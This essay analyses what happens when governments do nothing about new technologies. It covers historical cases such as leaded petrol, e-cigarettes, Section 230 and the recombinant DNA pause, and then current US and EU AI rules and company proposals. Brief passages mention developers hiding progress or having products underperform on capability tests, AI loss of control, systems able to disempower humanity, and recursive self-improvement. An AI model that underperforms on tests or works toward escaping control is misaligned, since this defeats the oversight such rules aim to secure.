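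Twelve days after the deadline, the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) repeated that commercial mining should not take place without rules. It put off deciding what the trigger meant, but promised to return to the question if somebody applied. By July 2026 the rules were still unfinished and 46 countries supported a moratorium or pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Companies with exploration contracts were slowing their work, which they blamed on the missing rules. African governments were still asking for inspection standards to be in place before the first application to mine.

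The Metals Company, which owns Nauru Ocean Resources, has meanwhile applied for permission under the law of the United States, which has not joined the convention. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected an answer by mid-December. The Authority's secretary-general has said that mining without the Authority's approval would violate international law. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues more narrowly that customary duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm bind the United States even outside the convention. One organisation's default may not hold back a company that can apply elsewhere.

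### Fees for reviewing chemicals

The EPA's power to charge fees under the chemicals law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Early that year, both houses of Congress held hearings on drafts that would have both renewed the fees and amended the law. The Senate hearing focused on the review of new chemicals. The deadline gave the drafters a chance to amend the law, because members who wanted the agency to keep its funding might accept changes they would otherwise have opposed.

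Congress passed neither draft. With the November elections approaching, it postponed the amendments and used the temporary budget to extend the fee power until 11 December 2026, according to Bergeson.

If the fees lapsed, companies would save money but would still have to wait for the agency's reviews, which would probably take longer. Companies that want faster reviews therefore have a reason to support the fees, so a threat from them to let the fees lapse is less credible. This would change if the review requirement itself expired, because companies could then begin production without waiting.

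### Expiry by date, capability or evidence

An expiry date is the simplest way to end a permission because nobody has to measure anything, but a technology may change a great deal before the date arrives. A product permitted for two years will be 16 times as capable when the permission ends if its capability doubles every six months, and four times as capable if it doubles every year. A shorter period would limit the change but require more frequent renewals.

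The regulator could instead end the permission when the product becomes four times as capable, which would take one year in the fast case and two in the slow one. However, somebody has to measure capability, and a developer has a reason to hide progress or make the product underperform on the test to keep its permission. The measure may also become outdated, as a computation threshold can. Investors would find it harder to plan because the end date would depend on technical progress.

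A third method ends the permission unless the developer supplies satisfactory evidence of safety. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the best access to the data, but the regulator needs enough staff to check the evidence. The law also has to settle what happens if the developer submits evidence on time and the regulator is late. US nuclear plants may continue to operate past the end of their licences if the operator applied for renewal at least five years earlier. This protects operators from a slow regulator, but it also extends the permission for as long as the regulator hasn't decided.

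| What ends a permission | What inaction produces | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A date arrives. | The permission ends on schedule. | The technology becomes dangerous before the date. |
| The product reaches a set capability. | The permission continues until somebody detects the change. | The developer hides its progress or the test becomes outdated. |
| The developer does not supply evidence of safety. | The permission ends if the developer is silent. | The regulator lacks the staff to check the evidence. |

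The methods can work together. A permission could last two years or until the product reached a set capability, whichever came first, and its renewal could depend on new evidence. If a bad test failed to detect that capability, the permission would still expire after two years. This combination would be more expensive to run than a single expiry date, so it makes most sense for products that could do serious harm between reviews.

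If lawmakers restrict a technology because it may become too powerful, lifting the restriction when the technology becomes more capable would defeat its purpose. Evidence of safety is a better condition for lifting it, provided that researchers can gather that evidence while the restriction is in force. A fixed expiry date may suit an emergency order that officials issue before they understand a danger, since it stops a hasty decision from becoming permanent. But if the danger turns out to be real, the people it threatens will need to win a vote to renew the order before it expires.

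## Technologies that spread while governments did not act

Most permissions for new technologies never expire, so a product can stay on sale for decades after people learn of its dangers. Leaded petrol and e-cigarettes spread across the United States this way. The commercial internet did too, although Congress and the president had chosen to leave it largely alone. By contrast, biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, paused some of their experiments in 1974, before any had caused harm.

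| | Leaded petrol | E-cigarettes | Commercial internet | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy default** | Companies could sell it. | Companies could sell them until 2016. After that they needed approval, but regulators did not insist on it. | Companies needed no licence and, from 1996, had little liability for users' posts. | Scientists could do most experiments without permission. |
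| **Who could change it** | Congress, states and cities | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Congress and the courts | Congress | Scientists and the agencies that funded them |
| **What people knew** | Lead was poisonous, but nobody had measured the long-term effects of exhaust fumes. | Nicotine was addictive, and many teenagers were using the products. | Almost nothing about social media, which barely existed | Nobody could estimate the risk. |
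| **How long change took** | 50 years from the first sales to federal limits | 10 years from the first federal law to a firm deadline | 22 years from the liability shield to its first major cut | 2 years from the pause to federal guidelines |
| **What became hard to undo** | Engine designs, refineries and lead in the soil | Addiction among teenagers and adults | Businesses built on users' posts | Very little |

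### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that societies can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A new product has few users and factories, but as it spreads, workers, investors and customers come to depend on it and resist restrictions. The same resistance can worsen policy drift by making existing rules for the technology harder to update.

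Governments can control new technologies despite the dilemma. Parson compared several decades of cases in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and found that governments had often managed new technologies well. If a new machine causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, regulators need not wait to see what happens. Airlines and nuclear power stations are complicated, but a fairly small number of skilled organisations run them, and almost everyone accepts the need for strict safety rules. Control was slower when scientists discovered a new kind of harm after an industry had formed around the product. For example, chemists found only in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, already in wide use, could destroy the ozone layer.

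Collingridge advised keeping decisions reversible. According to Genus and Stirling, he preferred systems made of many small units to those made of a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The adoption of leaded petrol was contrary to this advice, because car makers designed engines around a single fuel additive.

### Leaded petrol

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. That October a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect in busy streets. As Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?*, the official responsible for such research opposed an investigation. He thought it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a danger. Midgley told the Surgeon General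 that nobody had collected experimental data, but streets would probably contain too little lead to detect. Sales began in February 1923.

General Motors then paid for a study by the US Bureau of Mines. At first the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions, but by August 1924 it had agreed to let the Ethyl Corporation approve papers before publication. General Motors had helped to set up that company to sell the additive. In October, five of the 49 workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died and 35 others fell severely ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the bureau released preliminary findings that the public was not in danger.

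The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. A representative of the Ethyl Corporation described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save scarce oil. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted companies to have to prove a substance like this harmless before selling it, which amounted to a prohibitive default. But most of the public health experts thought a ban required strong evidence of harm. The company nevertheless suspended production while a committee of scientists investigated. The suspension changed the status quo but not the federal policy default, so the company did not need a federal licence to resume.

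The committee had seven months to examine 252 people, mostly drivers, garage workers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline if regulations controlled its distribution and use. It also warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and it urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The publicly funded research never took place. The Ethyl Corporation paid for later studies, and its scientific adviser, Robert Kehoe, reported no evidence of a hazard. Rosner and Markowitz point out that the committee had studied adults at work, although the main victims would be children who absorbed lead slowly.

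Leaded fuel made up 90 percent of US petrol between 1930 and 1976, according to *Ethyl lead gas history* (Kovarik, 2005). Kovarik writes that industry executives falsely claimed there was no alternative. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed health-based limits in February 1972, it argued that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. Even then, the official who drafted the proposal had trouble finding scientists who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The EPA issued its first limits in 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld them in 1976.

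By then, car makers no longer had the same interest in lead, because they were fitting catalytic converters to meet new pollution rules and lead ruins the converters. Without that change, the phase-out would probably have been slower. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

*Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest et al., 1983) found that Americans' average blood lead level fell by about 37 percent over those years, closely following the fall in the amount of lead in petrol. The average for children aged one to five fell from 15.2 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 0.83 in 2011–2016. Limits on lead in paint and food cans contributed to this longer decline, so the close match in the late 1970s is better evidence of petrol's effect. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, reports that there is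 now no known safe level of lead.

### E-cigarettes

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires companies to get the FDA's approval for new tobacco products, but the agency did not extend the law to e-cigarettes until 2016. The extension brought roughly 25,000 products under the law, including cigars and pipe tobacco. The law now prohibited e-cigarettes by default, but the FDA used its "enforcement discretion", meaning that it chose not to act against products already on sale. In 2017 it postponed the application deadline for e-cigarette companies to 2022.

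Meanwhile, the share of US high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 11.7 percent in 2017 and 27.5 percent in 2019, according to the US government's National Youth Tobacco Survey. Doctors and health groups sued the FDA. In May 2019 a federal judge ruled that the agency had postponed the deadline unlawfully, and found that its delay had contributed to the rise in youth use, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019).

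In *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), the plaintiffs wanted companies to apply for FDA approval within four months. The FDA replied that this could suddenly remove products from the market and send former smokers back to cigarettes. In July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland adopted the FDA's alternative, which gave companies ten months to apply and let products stay on sale for up to a year during the review. The judge wrote that the record showed "a purposeful avoidance by the industry" of the approval process. By the end of April 2019, the FDA had received just over 400 premarket applications, according to LexBlog.

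The court later moved the deadline to September 2020 because of the pandemic. Companies then applied for more than 6.5 million products. One company accounted for about 4.5 million of these, because every combination of flavour and strength counted separately. The FDA refused or rejected the great majority and by July 2025 had authorised only 39 e-cigarette products. In 2021 an office of the US Small Business Administration asked the FDA to seek more time for products still under review. The plaintiffs opposed this in *Opposition to SBA Advocacy Office Request for Extension of Court-Ordered One-Year Limit* (2021).

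The deadline prompted applications, but unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes remained widely available in shops. Its effect on teenage use is uncertain. Use among high school students fell to 19.6 percent in 2020 and 7.8 percent in 2024, but the 2020 survey ended before the deadline. An outbreak of lung injuries in 2019, a higher legal age for buying tobacco and school closures during the pandemic may all have contributed to the fall.

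### The early commercial internet

In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an online service that removed some offensive messages, as the publisher of the messages it left up. This gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of what their users post and lets them remove objectionable material in good faith. There are exceptions to the protection, such as for federal crimes and copyright. The House of Representatives had backed the idea by 420 votes to 4. Without the law, courts would have continued to decide who was liable, so online services owe this part of their legal freedom to government action.

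In July 1997 the Clinton White House published a policy of restraint for online commerce, arguing that the private sector should lead and that governments had to know "when not to act". It reasoned that technology was changing so fast that new regulations would probably be out of date before they took effect, and that rules written for telephones and television might not suit the internet. The president told federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). His adviser Ira Magaziner called the policy a government commitment not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

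The administration's restraint had limits. It wanted governments to enforce contracts, protect copyright and prevent fraud, and it continued to restrict exports of strong encryption. It also expected pressure for federal privacy rules to grow if companies failed to regulate themselves, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect children's privacy online.

The administration understood that early policies become entrenched, so it wanted countries to agree to keep online trade free of tariffs "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". The World Trade Organization adopted a moratorium on such duties in 1998. A government can therefore respond to the Collingridge dilemma by acting early either to protect a permission or to restrict a technology.

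People value many of the services that grew up under these policies. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) estimated that the typical American would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year and $8,400 to give up email. These figures come from hypothetical choices, so they may be too high. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of harm. People paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but also knew less about the news.

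Neither study measured the effects of Section 230. In 2000, the European Union adopted narrower legal protection, which a hosting service can lose if it knows about illegal material and does not remove it promptly. Europeans still got search engines and social media, which suggests that much of the benefit did not depend on the broader American rule. However, American companies developed many of these services in the United States, and some might not have started without that rule.

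Congress did not substantially narrow Section 230 until 2018, when it removed some protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. By then, large companies, small forums and review sites all relied on that protection from lawsuits. Repealing the law could lead them to delete lawful posts to avoid being sued.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. The virus can make human cells cancerous, and the bacterium, which is common in laboratories, also lives in the human gut. Other scientists urged him to stop, and he called off the experiment in early 1972 (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). As the techniques spread, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere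 to defer experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. Every laboratory observed the pause, despite protests, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with the strictest safeguards at the start, but that a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975). In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, the highest of which required airlocks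 and showers. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978, after experience suggested that the dangers were small. It also proposed moving the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions, as Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) report in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

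#### Why restraint was possible

The NIH funded most of this research in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines. The researchers were few and often knew one another, and an accident would probably have harmed their own staff first. They had no products on the market, so a pause did not threaten an established industry. They also asked to pause only some experiments and planned a conference to decide how to resume them.

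Self-interest also helped. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later statement that scientists had feared a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions" on their field. But at an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale University had argued that safety precautions would slow cancer research and that scientists should accept some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

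The pause went ahead despite international competition, but competition made the restrictions harder to maintain. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans were still exploring their own early results while asking everyone else to stop. Later, a committee of European biologists pressed the NIH to relax its rules. By late 1977 France had approved an experiment with virus DNA at a lower level of containment than the United States required. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe how the American public then learned from the *New York Times* that European scientists were doing studies that US rules still barred.

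It is hard to tell how much harm the restraint prevented, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared. Parson tentatively counts the case as a success but accepts that the scientists may have taken a serious risk and been lucky. The delay did little harm, however, and gave researchers time to develop safer bacteria.

### Selection and rival explanations

Historical cases can mislead because people tend to pick the ones that ended badly. Suppose scientists warned about 100 technologies and 10 later caused serious harm. Someone who studied only those 10 would find an early warning in each case and might conclude that governments should act on all such warnings. That policy would also have restricted the 90 technologies that did not cause serious harm. People soon forget false alarms, such as the fear that collisions in new particle accelerators could destroy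 the Earth.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation or alarm and judged only four to be real cases of needless regulation. This suggests that critics exaggerate how often governments overreact. But the 88 cases are not a random sample, and they would not include inventions that a rule prevented anyone from developing. The recombinant DNA pause is also a selective example, since people often cite it as a model because it ended well.

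Even a representative set of cases would not show that omission bias caused the inaction, because money, ignorance, political deadlock or a reasonable judgement could also have caused it.

E-cigarettes are the best example of omission bias here, though an imperfect one. The FDA already had the power to act and could see that youth use was rising. It gave great weight to the risk that removing e-cigarettes would drive adults back to smoking, although it admitted there was too little evidence to say whether e-cigarettes helped people quit. It was also stricter with new products. It sent warning letters about flavours such as "Heavy Custard Unicorn Cake" that were not on sale by August 2016, but let similar products that were on sale by then stay. This difference looks like status quo bias, but the FDA's caution could have been reasonable because users of existing products might have returned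 to cigarettes, and smoking is so deadly.

Leaded petrol is the case that lobbying explains best. The companies that profited from it paid for the research and could veto what the Bureau of Mines published. Emery Hayhurst, a respected health official, wrote an unsigned editorial defending the fuel in the *American Journal of Public Health* while secretly consulting for the Ethyl Corporation. Real ignorance also played a part. Doctors in the 1920s could not explain why lead affected people so differently, and the government prolonged that ignorance by leaving the research to the industry. Omission bias may explain why many experts wanted far stronger evidence for a ban than for continued sales, although their belief that oil was running out may also have contributed.

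The internet policy of the 1990s mostly reflected sound judgement about commerce and unavoidable ignorance about social media. The slow response to later harms looks more like deadlock, because many Republicans want to change Section 230 so that companies remove fewer posts, while many Democrats want them to remove more. Both parties can dislike the law without agreeing on a replacement.

The biologists' decision to pause in 1974 was reasonable given how little they knew, but omission bias may also have made it easier, since not doing an experiment is an omission. Berg stopped because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. A scientist who feels worse about causing an infection than about delaying a cure will be more willing to pause.

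## What happens under current AI rules if nobody acts

In December 2026, a company can train and release a general-purpose AI model in the United States or the European Union without an official's approval. Both have other rules on AI, and politicians and companies have proposed more. Many of these rules and proposals involve testing models, but they differ in whether training or release would go ahead if every official did nothing. For a proposal, this means officials doing nothing after legislators have passed it.

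### The United States

The June 2026 executive order leaves the permissive default in place. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to the order's text on the White House website.

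Those 30 days are not a waiting period, because a developer can release its model at any time, whether it shares nothing or shares the model and hears nothing back. Developers also lose nothing if the agencies miss their deadline. The framework covers models based only on their cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model whose only dangerous ability was helping people make biological weapons. Even this voluntary arrangement met resistance. Trump had postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

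The order's provision that it does not authorise mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and it does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand export licences for Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's text.

#### Attempts to suspend state laws

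California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and report on the capabilities and risks of their strongest models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains. California's law, SB 53, also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, but neither state makes developers wait for approval.

Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have repeatedly tried to suspend them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. A president cannot repeal state laws, so in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The department then intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

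In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The suspension would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", and the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft followed in September. It would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026)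 reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Congress has enacted none of these proposals, so the state laws remain in force. People who want to suspend them face the same vetoes as people who want a federal licence. If Congress passed the June draft and then did nothing more, states would regain their powers when its three-year limit ended, and supporters of a longer suspension would have to win another vote.

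Suspending the state laws would remove some of the public's information about AI models and stop a state from introducing its own licence. It would not change whether a model can go on sale today, because releases go ahead with or without those laws.

#### Bills that would pause development

Two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders would reverse the default. He and Representative Greg Casar announced one of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Their official summary describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause in other advanced AI development. Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would end only when a new federal regulator was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models.

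If officials did nothing after the bill passed, the pause would never end. To end it, Congress would have to fund the regulator, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and its staff would have to write the rules. Anyone who wanted AI development to stop for good could try to delay one of those steps. Developers would want the pause to end and might lobby for a larger budget for their regulator, much as chemical companies that want faster reviews have a reason to support the EPA's fees.

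The permanent ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some models already on sale might meet the first definition, depending on how a court read "broad range", and no regulator could then lift the ban on them. Individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The full text was not public when Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its level of support as unclear. Congress has not passed the bill.

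In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a passage that would require that law to end the moratorium expressly. No agency could lift the moratorium, and 41 senators could block a bill to lift it by refusing to end debate. Developers could still train models in their existing data centres.

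Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but many of its duties start later. Those duties begin on the dates set in the Act unless legislators vote to change it, so the rules become stricter if nobody acts.

The EU's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, but ComplexDiscovery noted that the delay would take effect only after publication in the EU's official journal. The EU published the amendment on 24 July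 and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley, six days before the old start date. If the EU had published it ten days later, the high-risk duties would have applied for a few days even though every institution had agreed to postpone them.

The table shows the main changes. The dates for high-risk systems come from the National Law Review and ComplexDiscovery, those for marking AI-generated content from Lewis Silkin (2026), and the date of the new bans from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

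| Duty | Original start | Final start |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original law | 2 December 2026 |

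The two duties in the last rows began this month without a further vote. The high-risk duties will also take effect automatically in 2027 and 2028 unless legislators postpone them again. Opponents therefore need a majority before each date, whereas supporters can keep the duties on schedule by blocking agreement. The first postponement shows such a majority is possible.

The delay also has a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A later start date lets more systems qualify for this exemption.

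Even after the duties begin, makers of stand-alone high-risk systems will usually assess their own compliance, and most of these systems will not need official approval. A recruitment tool that passed its maker's assessment could go on sale without any action by regulators, although its maker would risk a fine if the assessment was wrong.

Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, kept 2 August 2026 as the planned date to start enforcement, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment expanded its enforcement role. The Commission can fine a developer or require it to withdraw a model, but developers do not have to wait for the AI Office before releasing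 one. The European default for these models is therefore permissive, as it is in the United States, although European officials have more legal powers if they choose to act.

### What the companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another in November. All three would have developers do more testing, but they would give officials different powers over the results.

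#### An evaluator that cannot block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, would run the evaluation once it had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

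OpenAI's plan is more permissive than the 1938 drug law, which let officials stop a sale by objecting or delay it by asking for more evidence. Under the plan, an objection would not stop the release, and a slow evaluation would not delay it past the deadline.

OpenAI relies on other pressures. Developers would publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded, and they would remain liable for severe harms. Federal agencies could use only models that had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline might therefore have no government customers for it until somebody evaluated it.

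Khan (2026), whose analysis *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* has the same title as OpenAI's plan, points out that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. There is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers it is meant to assess, such as loss of control over a model. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI was ready, neither set of rules would work in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by making the override take effect only when CAISI began its evaluations, so that federal inaction would leave the state laws in place.

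#### An agency that can block after a violation

Anthropic (2026) proposes giving the government more power. Its framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

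A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

Remedies would include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

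Khan compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, but the defaults differ. A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until the agency certifies it, whereas a developer under Anthropic's framework could release a model unless regulators intervened. The developer would still commit a violation if it failed to publish its documents.

Anthropic also offers legislators several ways to limit the agency, such as making it sue for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own judgement of the risk. Both limits protect developers from arbitrary decisions, which may matter to a company that had to withdraw Fable 5 within days of its launch. But they also increase the number of people who can allow a release by failing to act. If legislators adopted both, an evaluator would have to report a problem, the agency would have to sue and a judge would have to rule before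 a release could be blocked. For imminent catastrophes, Anthropic suggests temporary measures or a faster court process.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about state laws. OpenAI treats three existing state laws as the basis for a federal law that would replace them. Anthropic wants states to keep their full powers unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

#### A waiting period

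In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a broader limit on the pace of development. He rejects a general pause because he considers it infeasible and thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

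Under the plan that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, developers would assess the risks when they began training a powerful model or using it internally, and testers could block internal training as well as releases. Regulation would therefore start earlier than OpenAI's pre-release evaluation, but the power to block would have no effect unless testers used it. The plan also includes thresholds that would block a more capable model if safety and security had not improved to match. These could work as a prohibitive default if the developer had to supply the evidence.

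The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This combines both kinds of default, because the use is forbidden during the wait and permitted afterwards, even if no official has looked at the model. The wait gives a regulator time to find a reason to object, so its value depends on how many people are looking for one.

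Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the legal proposal. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

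### What the companies require of themselves

A company's safety policy can let work continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous, or stop it until somebody shows that it is safe. Some policies switch between the two. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, development continues until a model reaches a listed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. At a higher level, it also needs safeguards during development.

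Anthropic's early policies worked similarly. From 2023 the company promised to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It also treated some inconclusive results as if they had shown a danger. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards before releasing the model.

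Anthropic weakened its promise to stop in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February. It dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and put more weight on published risk reports and outside reviews. The policy remains voluntary and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such exceptions protect a cautious company from losing its customers to a reckless one. But if several companies have them, one company relaxing its safeguards could allow the others to do the same.

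In November 2026 Anthropic added stricter defaults for its own work. Besides the 14-day wait, it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Parekh, it also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. If nobody at Anthropic completes that work, the models stay unreleased. The training delay has a weaker default, because training can begin when it ends unless the company extends it.

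Amodei describes the waiting period as an experiment, and a company can drop an experiment without anyone else's consent. California's SB 53 gives some legal force to a large developer's published safety framework, since the state can fine the developer for breaking it. The developer can still revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. A promise to stop is therefore less secure than a law with the same wording, because a company could not amend the law when a rival pulled ahead.

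### The defaults compared

The table applies the test to the main rules and proposals. In the rows for proposals, it assumes that legislators have passed them.

| Rule or proposal | Default | Who must act to change the result | Deadline | What official silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 (in force) | Permissive | An agency using another law, or Congress | None that delays a release | Release goes ahead. |
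| EU rules for general-purpose models (in force) | Permissive | The AI Office | None before release | Release goes ahead. |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (postponed) | Permissive for now, with duties to follow | EU legislators | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The duties begin. |
| Suspension of state laws (House draft) | Permissive | Congress | Three years | States regain their powers. |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Prohibitive | The new regulator for the pause, Congress for the ban | None | Advanced development stays paused. |
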